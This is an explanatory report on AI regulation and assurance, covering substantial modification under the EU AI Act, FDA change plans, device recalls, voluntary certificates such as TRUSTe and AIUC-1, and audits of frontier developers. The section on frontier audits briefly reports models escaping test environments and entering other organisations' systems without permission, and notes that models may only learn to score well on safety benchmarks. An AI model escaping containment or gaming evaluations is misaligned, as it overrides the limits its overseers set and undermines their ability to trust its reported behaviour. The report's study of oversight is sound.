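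A provider can reuse some of its earlier evidence in a new assessment. The Commission's *Blue Guide* to EU product rules says that manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. The provider could probably keep its evidence on logging, but would have to test accuracy, bias and robustness again. Its contract with the model's supplier should also prohibit replacing the model without notice, because the provider could otherwise sell a substantially modified system without knowing it.

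A university starts using the marks to decide which applicants to admit. Nobody has changed any code, but Annex III lists admission and the evaluation of learning outcomes as separate uses. According to CERRE, a shift from one listed use to another can be assumed to be substantial. The university made the change, so it takes on the provider's duties, including the new assessment.

The case is less clear if the provider extends the tool from history essays to geography essays, because the listed use stays the same. Much depends on whether the original documentation described the purpose as marking "history essays" or "school essays". The broader description would give the provider more freedom to add subjects, but only if it had tested the tool on subjects other than history.

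Before any of these updates, the provider might want to try the new version in a few schools while the others keep the old one, as software companies routinely do. CERRE warns that authorities might treat such a trial of a high-risk system as deployment of the modified system. The Act's separate procedure for tests in real conditions requires a test plan, registration and the informed consent of participants.

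### Small updates and connected systems

A provider can also change a system considerably through many small updates. If each of ten updates lowers agreement for second-language writers by half a point, each looks harmless, but together they lower it by five points. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check on whether small updates have together become substantial, and weigh this against the extra burden on providers.

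CERRE generally favours keeping routine updates outside the rules. Its project received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, but the argument is still reasonable because a provider that fears a new assessment may delay an improvement. A periodic check would also take little work if the provider compared each new version with both the version it originally assessed and the previous release.

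Connected systems are harder to deal with. In CERRE's example, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' surgical risk and another to raise the alarm if they deteriorate on the ward. The second system uses the risk score to set its alarm threshold. The provider of the first system recalibrates it, as planned, and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may miss patients it would have caught before, even though nobody has modified it.

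Neither provider has necessarily made a substantial modification. Article 72 requires monitoring to include interaction with other AI systems where relevant, but the provider of the risk score may not know which systems use it. The hospital is better placed to notice the problem and could ask its suppliers to announce recalibrations in advance.

### Whether the updated system is still the one assessed

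Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that these rules depend on the old philosophical question of when a thing that changes remains the same thing. He imagines a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its decisions. Hospital engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable, so the provider insists that it is the same system, but many clinicians believe it is a different one and want a full reassessment.

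Ferrario's answer builds on a theory of artefacts by the philosophers Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas. On his account, an AI system remains the same over time if three things do:

- its function, such as sorting patients by priority;
- its "trustworthiness profile", meaning the set of requirements it has to meet in its context, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability;
- its "trustworthiness level", a measure of how well it meets them.

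Unless the provider had planned for the new fairness constraints and explanations, the emergency system fails this test even if its accuracy is stable, because they changed its profile. The Act's test similarly depends on the intended purpose and compliance with the requirements, but it does not combine the requirements into an overall level.

Ferrario's approach is useful because it makes the provider state what must stay constant before anyone argues about an update. As a legal test, however, it would be too strict, because if the level must stay exactly the same, an update that improves accuracy by half a point creates a new system. A single level could also stay the same when a gain in accuracy offsets a decline in fairness, whereas the Act requires a system to meet each requirement separately. Limits for each requirement, like those in the essay marker's retraining plan, avoid both problems.

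### Change control plans for medical devices in the United States

US regulators have more experience with planned changes. In December 2022, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying to the FDA again. The FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and an updated version in August 2025. It recommends that a plan contain:

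- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with acceptance criteria set in advance;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another.

For example, a company whose software detects suspected strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for new brands of scanner. The plan would specify the test data and the lowest acceptable detection rate. If the retrained software fell below that rate, the company could not release it under the plan. The changes must also stay within the device's intended use, so the company could not use the plan to add tumour detection.

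The FDA's approach is close to the AI Act's exemption, but the FDA reviews the change plan before the manufacturer can use it. The essay marker's provider sets the limits itself, and could have chosen ten points instead of three without outside approval. An outside review of the change plan alone would take much less work than a full assessment by a notified body, and would be a sensible addition to internal control.

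### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Recalls give some idea of how often approved devices prove faulty. In a study published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025, Branden Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, or about 6%. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls took place within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the share for comparable devices in general.

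Lee and colleagues suggested that limited clinical testing before release might explain the early recalls, because the FDA's most common route to market often requires no trial in patients. The numbers need some care:

- In the United States, a "recall" includes corrections such as a software update, so most of these devices did not necessarily disappear from hospitals.
- The fault may have been in another part of the device and not in the AI.
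- Many of the devices were new. A device authorised in early 2024 could only have had an early recall by the end of the study, which raises the share of early recalls.
- Nobody recalls a device for a fault that nobody has noticed.

Even so, the study is a good reason to monitor a new system most closely in its first year. A provider that checks only once every 12 months could miss the period when many faults become apparent.

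### Suspension, withdrawal and recall

If monitoring shows that a system no longer meets the requirements, several parties can act. The AI Act distinguishes between withdrawal, which stops further supply, and recall, which takes a system out of use where deployers already have it. For online software, the provider can carry out a recall by disabling access.

| Measure | Who can take or order it | Effect |
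|---|---|---|
| Restriction, suspension or withdrawal of a certificate | The notified body that issued it | The provider loses some or all of the approval it needs to sell the system |
| Withdrawal from the market | Provider; market surveillance authority; AI Office for systems it supervises | No further supply |
| Recall | The same as for withdrawal from the market | Deployers return the system, or it is disabled or taken out of service |
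| Suspension of use | Deployer | The organisation stops using the system |

Before acting against a certificate, a notified body can set a deadline for the provider to correct the fault. If it does act, it must give reasons. The essay marker has no certificate, so if its provider does nothing, only a public authority can take the system off the market.

A provider that has reason to believe its system does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must inform its deployers. If an authority finds the breach first, it can set the provider a deadline of at most 15 working days to act. If the provider still does not act, the authority can itself prohibit, withdraw or recall the system. The authority can also order measures against a system that meets every requirement but still presents a risk, so even a system with a valid certificate can be recalled.

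The AI Office has similar powers over systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, with some exceptions. According to the Future of Life Institute's text of the amendment, the AI Office must notify the national authority before it orders a withdrawal or recall. If a company ignores the order, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

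An authority also has to decide which systems an order covers. The provider of Ferrario's emergency system had sold licences to 12 healthcare institutions, and if each institution had modified its copy, a fault in one might not exist in the others. Ferrario points out that the Act has no test for whether two systems in use at the same time are the same. Until it has one, an authority could reasonably start with every copy that shares the faulty component and exempt any copy whose deployer can show it is unaffected.

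Deployers have duties of their own, even before anyone orders a recall. A school that has reason to think the essay marker presents a risk, even when teachers follow the instructions, must:

- stop using it;
- inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay;
- in the case of a serious incident, inform the provider first and immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authority;
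- cooperate with the authority's investigation.

The school should also preserve the logs and have enough teachers available to mark by hand in case a recall comes during the exam season. A recall stops future use of the tool, but marks it has already given remain valid until the school or exam board reviews them, which the AI Act's rules on recall do not require.

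## Choosing a voluntary certificate and judging its worth

Most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply before December 2027, and many AI products will never be high-risk. Vendors can still pay for a certificate that no law requires. Its value to a customer depends on what the certifier examined and which companies chose to apply. In at least one well-studied case, certified companies were worse than uncertified ones.

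### What buyers cannot see for themselves

A hospital that buys a chatbot for booking appointments knows much less about it than the vendor does. Economists call this information asymmetry. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, distinguish two kinds of quality that buyers struggle to check:

- Credence attributes become visible only as patterns over many observations. A patient who gets a wrong answer cannot tell whether the chatbot does worse with people who write poor English, but someone with the records of 10,000 conversations can.
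- "Potemkin" attributes are invisible from outside, however long anyone watches. Examples are how thoroughly the vendor tested the chatbot before release and whether it followed its own ethics policy.

A certifier can collect the data for the first kind and inspect company records for the second. If buyers trust the result, a careful vendor can charge more, which gives other vendors a reason to improve.

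Cihon and colleagues describe two ways a certificate can fail. It may be inaccurate, as when a company writes a policy for the auditor and then ignores it. Or the company may meet every criterion, but the criteria may not achieve their purpose. For instance, a scheme that required hospitals' chatbots to use a particular diverse dataset could hold vendors back once a better dataset became available.

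### What the main certificates cover

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | IEEE CertifAIEd | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | An organisation's management system for AI | A particular AI product, against ethics criteria | A particular AI agent and its vendor's controls |
| Who does the work | A certification body | An assessor authorised by IEEE, which then issues the certificate | The company AIUC tests the agent; an auditor reviews the other evidence |
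| How long it lasts | Normally three years, with yearly surveillance audits | Until the expiry date on the certificate | 12 months, with new tests at least every three months |
| What it leaves open | Whether any particular system is safe | How a customer will use the product | How the vendor's other agents behave |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires an organisation to set a policy for AI, assess risks, assign responsibilities, monitor results and correct failures. The certification body first reads the organisation's documents, then uses interviews and records to check whether staff follow them. Unlike EN 18286, the European standard on quality management, ISO/IEC 42001 gives an organisation no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

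ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) adds AI-specific requirements to the general standard for management-system auditors. It is meant to make certification bodies competent and consistent when they audit against ISO/IEC 42001. A buyer can ask whether the certifier's accreditation covers these audits.

Like other audits of a company's procedures, even a very competent audit under 42001 does not show that any particular AI system is safe.

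Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026), in *CEDAR-42001*, tried to estimate how much a conformity result leaves out. They broke the standard down into 159 questions and audited an invented operator of autonomous vehicles. For each requirement, they judged whether the company met it and, separately, how well developed the underlying practice was. Nearly 90% of the entries conformed, but only 34% of those reached the level they called high assurance. Under other reasonable definitions of high assurance, the figure ranged from 22% to 46%. Because the company and its records were invented, these percentages are weak evidence about real certificate holders, but they show how a company can pass almost every item with fairly weak practices.

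Surve and colleagues also examined a real accident from October 2023, in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled over with the pedestrian still underneath it. An audit of Cruise's management might have found the weaknesses in incident reporting that investigators later identified, but finding out whether the car could keep track of a person beneath it would have required testing the car.

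The engineering association IEEE certifies products through its CertifAIEd scheme, which was still being developed when Cihon and colleagues surveyed the field in 2021. An assessor first considers the ethical risks of a product in its intended setting, then checks it against criteria on transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. IEEE reviews the assessment and issues the certificate. Because it covers the product, this certificate is closer to what a customer wants to know than a management certificate is. But ethics criteria depend heavily on the setting, so a certificate for a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits would be weak evidence about the same chatbot advising people on debt.

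### A certificate tied to insurance

AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks, such as issuing refunds, with little supervision. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched it in 2025. The scheme has more than 50 controls covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a computer security non-profit, certification is based on quarterly attacks on the agent to look for weaknesses and a yearly review of the vendor's operational, legal and technical controls. The certificate lasts 12 months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, a vendor that holds it.

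Quarterly testing suits agents better than a single test every few years, because vendors change their models so often. ElevenLabs obtained insurance for its AI voice agents through AIUC-1 certification, which involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks. If an agent completed 5,000 independent trials without failing, its true failure rate would probably be below 0.06%, but only in situations like those simulated. An agent that handled 10,000 such conversations a day could still fail six times.

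The scheme's most unusual feature is its link to insurance. S&P Global reports that large insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, have asked regulators to let them limit their liability for AI-related claims. A certificate that helps a vendor get insurance could therefore be worth more to the vendor than one that only provides a logo to display.

Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. AIUC also accredits the auditors, which public or otherwise independent bodies do for ISO/IEC 42001. The vendor chooses which of those auditors to hire. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's team helps the vendor find and close gaps before the audit. The AI Act bars notified bodies from this kind of consultancy.

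AIUC's founders reply that insurance keeps them honest, because they lose money if a certified agent causes damage. This argument is good if AIUC pays the claims, but Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* describes AIUC as earning commission on a partner insurer's policies without carrying the full risk itself. (Mindgard sells security testing for AI, so it may have an interest in the comparison.) A run of expensive claims could still lead the partner to drop AIUC, though that threat is weaker and slower than having to pay the claims itself.

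Outside organisations have begun to support the scheme. The Cloud Security Alliance lets certified companies show the AIUC-1 mark in its public registry, although it also contributes to the standard. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the American accountants' institute AICPA partnered with AIUC in October 2026 on a certification covering business risks from AI systems and agents. The institute's long experience of rules for auditors could help if it uses the partnership to separate AIUC's roles.

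### Reading a scope statement

Every certificate has a scope, and marketing tends to imply a broader one. In November 2024, Amazon Web Services announced that it had obtained accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certification for four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Customers could use that list to check whether the certification covered the services they used.

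The certificate covers the management system behind the services. It does not certify that Transcribe turns speech into text accurately, or equally well for different accents. The list of covered services also leaves out Rekognition, Amazon's service for analysing faces and images, so in 2024 a customer using Rekognition could not have relied on the certificate. Companies change the scope of their certificates, so a buyer should read the current version.

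Bedrock gives customers access to models that other companies trained. Amazon's certificate covers how Amazon manages the service, but not how those companies chose their training data. Nor does it cover an employer that builds a recruitment tool on Bedrock, since the employer has its own risks to manage and may well be the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act.

The next document to request is the statement of applicability, in which the company lists which of the standard's controls it applies and explains why it left out the others. A firm that only buys finished AI tools can sensibly leave out controls on training data, but the same exclusion should worry a buyer if the firm trains its own models.

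Zeltser advises buyers relying on an AIUC-1 certificate to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. The standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to submit. For example, if the audit covered a support agent that could look up orders, and the vendor later gave it permission to issue refunds, the audit would not have tested how it handles them. Zeltser also recommends asking for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the yearly audit. He suggests looking closely at the evidence on safety and social effects, because a vendor can satisfy some of those controls with documents alone.

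### The privacy seal that less trustworthy sites displayed

The clearest evidence on what a voluntary certificate can be worth comes from website privacy seals. From the late 1990s, a Californian organisation called TRUSTe sold seals that sites displayed on their registration and payment pages. Microsoft and eBay both had one.

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether sites with the seal deserved more trust. For about half a million of the most visited sites, he compared the certifiers' membership lists with safety data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software automatically visited sites. The software gave each web form a separate email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed programs from the sites on isolated virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman made the same comparison for BBBOnLine, a competing privacy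 seal.

| Seal | Certified sites | Of these, untrustworthy | Share | Share among sites without the seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The result held when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or had email forms, and when he allowed for a site's popularity and type. These checks make it less likely that certified sites did worse only because they were more complex and so had more ways to fail an automated test. BBBOnLine's members did better than average, but there were so few of them that the difference could be chance.

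A test email address given to one certified site, which offered "free" gifts, received 485 emails a week. TRUSTe investigated another company, Gratis Internet, in 2004 after complaints and found nothing wrong. New York's attorney general later showed that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, contrary to its privacy policy.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, stating that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had needed to make changes first. It could also fairly object that its seal concerned privacy, while SiteAdvisor measured junk mail and spyware, which TRUSTe's rules barely restricted. Edelman answered that ordinary users take a seal as a general sign of good practice. His seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed, is a reason for some caution, but the software rated certified and uncertified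 sites by the same method.

### Why bad companies may apply first

Edelman attributed the result to adverse selection, in which the people or firms most eager for a deal are those the other side least wants. A dubious company may gain a lot from a seal, while a well-known one gains little because its customers already trust it. If the certifier checks applicants only lightly, dubious companies become over-represented among certificate holders.

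In a hypothetical market of 2,000 AI vendors, 200 sell an unsafe product. If 10% of the sound vendors and 40% of the unsafe ones apply for a certificate, the certifier receives 180 sound applicants and 80 unsafe ones. If it refuses 12% of all applicants, as TRUSTe reported doing, and every refusal is correct, it turns away 31 unsafe vendors and certifies 49. About 21% of certified vendors are then unsafe. That is a smaller share than among the applicants but about twice the 10% in the whole market, so a buyer would do better choosing a vendor at random from the market than relying on the certificate.

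Edelman uses Bayes' rule to show that a certificate is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy companies are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. In his data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal. In the invented market, unsafe vendors are four times as likely to apply as safe ones, so the certifier has to refuse more than three-quarters of them before its certificate is evidence of safety. If it refuses 90% of them, 8 of its 188 certified vendors, or about 4%, are unsafe.

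Edelman suggests that some users are slow to learn that a seal is worthless, so a certifier can benefit for years from the reputation of its first members. TRUSTe's history fits this. SiteAdvisor later rated none of the 28 sites TRUSTe had certified in January 1998 as untrustworthy. By January 2006 the list had grown to 1,554 sites, of which 3.4% were rated untrustworthy. (That is lower than 5.4% because it covers the whole membership, including less visited sites.) Edelman had to judge the older members by their later behaviour, so the trend is less certain than the main comparison.

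### What the Federal Trade Commission did

TRUSTe also failed to do some of the checks it had promised. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a settlement with the company in November 2014. According to the FTC (2015), TRUSTe had skipped annual recertifications more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and had also misrepresented itself as a non-profit. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) reported that the company had become a for-profit business in 2008 and settled without admitting wrongdoing.

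TRUSTe paid $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed review. A single site could pay up to $7,999 a year for its seal. The order probably mattered more than the money, because it banned TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process and required it to keep detailed records of its work under the US law on children's online privacy.

The case shows that a public authority can hold a voluntary certifier to account even if no law requires the certificate. But the FTC acted because TRUSTe had described its own checks falsely. A certifier that openly promised very little and kept that promise would have been much harder to hold to account on these grounds. Edelman had noted that TRUSTe, in its terms, told users not to rely on its certifications.

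### How labels affect people's trust

A weak seal can do harm because labels can influence whether people trust a system. For the 2023 paper *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, chosen to resemble the general population, about AI in low-stakes and high-stakes situations. A label increased people's trust and their willingness to use the system in both, and they wanted labels more when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could ease their worries about data protection, but they were less convinced that it could settle whether the system performed well.

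*In Seal We Trust?* (2024), a later experiment by Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues, found that labels mattered less. Seals generally had no effect on participants' trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the issuing institution. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but they understood these seals least.

The two studies used different scenarios and labels, so they don't directly contradict each other. Both measured how people responded to a label, but participants couldn't find out whether their trust was justified. If a label works mainly through the issuer's reputation, a well-known organisation with weak checks could mislead more people than an obscure one. People also respond most to labels when the stakes are high, which is when misplaced trust does the most harm.

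### Designs that keep bad applicants out

The obvious remedy is to examine applicants properly. BBBOnLine required them to belong to a local business bureau and have a satisfactory record on complaints, whereas TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. BBBOnLine's checks slowed certification. It had a backlog of applications, issued only 631 privacy certificates and eventually closed the scheme to new applicants. A certifier of AI agents that wanted thousands of clients would face the same pressure to check each one less.

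Cihon and colleagues recommend that assessors be independent, gather their own evidence and return regularly. They add that failing must hurt the applicant's reputation or sales, and that the process should not be so burdensome that good companies stay away. A slow and expensive process can cause adverse selection by driving away sound vendors who don't need the certificate and leaving the ones who do.

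Complaints are another source of evidence. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints between January 2003 and the time of Edelman's study, and concluded that not one required a member to change anything. Edelman proposed that regulators make certifiers publish complaints, or collect the complaints themselves. He also proposed making certifiers liable for negligent certificates. Either measure would give certifiers more reason to be strict, and publication would be fairly cheap to introduce.

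Making the certificate compulsory removes the problem, because good and bad companies then all have to apply. Buyers can get a weaker version of this effect without a law. If every large hospital required a particular certificate from its suppliers, good vendors would apply too, and the holders would look more like the whole market, though the certifier would still have to fail the bad vendors.

### The case for certifying before the law does

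Defenders of voluntary schemes argue that good practice often starts with private bodies and becomes law later. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity, and its appliance tests became a model for product safety. Car insurers later did something similar with crash tests, and AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that "it's not Toyota that does the car crash testing".

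*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that insurers cannot wait for years of claims data, as they usually do, because agents change too quickly for old losses to predict new ones. Trout and several of his co-authors work for AIUC, and others come from insurers, universities and AI developers. The paper recommends that insurers base prices partly on how an agent performs in tests, and consider which standards a customer has passed an audit against. A vendor with a poor result would then pay more or get no cover. This would also counter adverse selection, since an insurer that pays claims has a reason to reject bad applicants.

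The insurer's incentive covers only harm that leads to claims. An insurer has a strong reason to care whether an agent issues false refunds, but much less reason to care whether a recruitment tool ranks older applicants too low, because those applicants rarely find out. The cover may also have gaps, so a buyer considering an "insured" agent should read the exclusions. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by failures at the companies that supply the underlying models. Three suppliers account for more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could cause losses for many policyholders at once.

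Some evidence links voluntary certificates to real improvement. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, in which certified companies were more likely to have the practices it requires, and companies with those practices had better environmental results. These are correlations, and cleaner companies may simply have been more willing to apply, but they show that voluntary certification doesn't have to turn out as TRUSTe's did.

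Defenders of voluntary certificates can also point out that ISO/IEC 42001 was available almost three years before the first harmonised standard under the AI Act. Companies and auditors have used that time to learn how to examine AI. Trout and colleagues suggest that when private standards prove effective, governments should recognise them in official guidance or make them a condition for public contracts.

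Governments should ask for evidence that a certification scheme works before they endorse it. In 1999 the FTC endorsed private seals, including TRUSTe, as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy. Edelman's data came years later, and only because another company had built software to check the sites. An AI certifier seeking official recognition could make such a check much easier by publishing how many applicants it refuses, which tests they fail, and how often certified systems later cause incidents compared with uncertified ones.

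## Auditing the developers of the most capable models

Most of the chatbots and agents that vendors certify run on models from a handful of companies. Ordinary certification is meant for finished products with known uses, so it is hard to apply to these companies. Governments and some developers have therefore turned to outside audits of the companies themselves. These audits are new, and the developers still control much of what auditors see and what the public can read.

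### Why product certification fits poorly

Under the AI Act, an assessor judges a high-risk system against its intended purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. One customer uses it to draft a wedding speech and another to write software for a power station. The developer cannot list every use in advance or set an acceptable error rate for each.

Standards for general-purpose models are missing too, and nobody yet knows what they should require for the gravest risks. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on benchmarks of good behaviour, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

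Product law also applies too late, because it takes effect when a company puts a product on the market, and a model can cause harm before that. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed four cases in which models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments.

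An auditor can examine the developer's safety framework, a document in which the company states which dangerous capabilities it looks for and what it will do when a model has them. The auditor can ask whether the company follows the framework and whether the framework is good enough. Checking adherence resembles conformity assessment, because the framework supplies the requirements. But the company wrote those requirements and can rewrite them, so a developer with a weak framework could pass easily. An audit report should at least identify which version of the framework the auditor used.

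### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI. The accord is two pages long. According to Mascellino, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection:

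- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and ensures that the company corrects the faults.

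Because its controls cover training, the accord applies to conduct that a product certificate would miss. It originally had no deadlines, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those that the administration and the companies agreed on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The deadline for the board committee is softer. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January. The auditors' work has no deadline, so a company could hire a firm on 30 December and receive its report years later.

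Oddly, the companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards for the controls must exist. An auditor hired this early could point out gaps in a draft of the standards, but if it helps to write them, it will later be judging its own work.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no enforcement mechanism for the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse the models. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which acted against the privacy certifier TRUSTe for skipping checks it had promised. The Commission might bring a similar case against a developer that advertised an outside audit and never had one.

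### The European code and the Illinois law

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but it helps companies comply with binding duties under the AI Act. The Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate their models and reduce serious risks. A developer that signs the code's safety and security chapter commits to writing a framework and to having qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to its own tests.

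The code lets a developer do without outside evaluators for a particular risk in two cases. The first is when the model is similar to, or no more dangerous than, one already shown to be acceptably safe. The second is when the developer has searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is reasonable while competent evaluators are scarce, though a developer that offers poor terms may get no suitable applicants.

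| Question | White House accord | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires the assessor? | The developer | The developer |
| Against which standard? | The developer's own controls, with minimum standards still to come | The code's rules on evaluation and the limits in the developer's framework |
| With what access? | Left to the developer and the auditor | Adequate access to the model, information and time |
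| Who sees the result? | The board committee | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary where this helps to assess or reduce the risk |
| What follows from failure? | No penalty | No penalty under the code, but fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act itself |

Under both the European code and the accord, the developer chooses its own assessor, which gives the assessor the usual reason to please its client. The larger difference is that under the code a European authority receives the results and can fine the developer, while under the accord the results go no further than a committee of the developer's own board. Meta signed the accord but declined to sign the European code in 2025.

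Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory, whereas signatories of the accord have only promised to be audited in 2027. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The rest of the law resembles those of California and New York, which require such developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Because the audits are annual, they will take place whether or not a company has just released a model, which suits risks that arise during training.

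### How much assurance an audit gives

Two companies could both report that they had "passed an independent audit" after very different amounts of scrutiny. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show the difference. A higher level means readers can have more confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not that the company is safer, since an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are bad.

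At AAL-1 ("limited assurance"), auditors spend a few weeks on one system. They can query several versions of the model with different settings, and they get a little non-public information about it and the decisions behind it.

At AAL-2, "moderate assurance", the audit takes months or longer and covers the company's practices as well as one or more systems. Auditors see some of the model's internal values, samples of training and testing logs, and records of how the company allocates computing power. They can remove the model's safeguards for testing, and they interview staff who work on safety, security, policy and products. They also read the company's unredacted safety cases.

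AAL-3 and AAL-4 would require more than AAL-2. At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors would continuously verify the company's claims, using methods that work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

The levels would be an easy way to fill one gap in the White House accord. If each signatory stated the level of its audit, a customer or an official could tell a three-week test of a chatbot from a six-month examination of a company. However, the levels only describe how thoroughly the auditor looked, so somebody still has to decide which findings are acceptable.

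### What METR was allowed to see at Anthropic

The most detailed recent example of such scrutiny is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, assessed how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors could soon have systems much more capable than those its safeguards were designed for.

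METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

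METR called the access unprecedented. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what the access covered, which includes training metrics, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts of how a future model would perform. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

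The assessment is hard to place on Brundage's scale. It lasted eleven weeks and drew on interviews and computing records, as an AAL-2 audit would. But the assessors did not test the models or remove any safeguards, and they studied one question, not the company's whole approach to safety. A reader who knew only that METR had spent nearly three months inside Anthropic could easily overestimate how much it had checked.

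### What METR found

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Several figures lie behind this, and they measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About 2 times | METR's overall judgement; 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it |
| 1.9 times | Growth in a combined benchmark score since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
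| 1.4 times | The same comparison with models from all developers included |
| About 12 times | How much faster staff felt the best internal model made their own work, in informal polls |

The polls are the weakest evidence. Staff voted with emoji reactions in a chat program, and METR treated the results as very loose. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait days for it to run, and the experiment may produce nothing useful.

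The benchmark figure has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times, but Brinsa explains that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. With other reasonable choices in the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR offered two explanations for why the figure across all developers was lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

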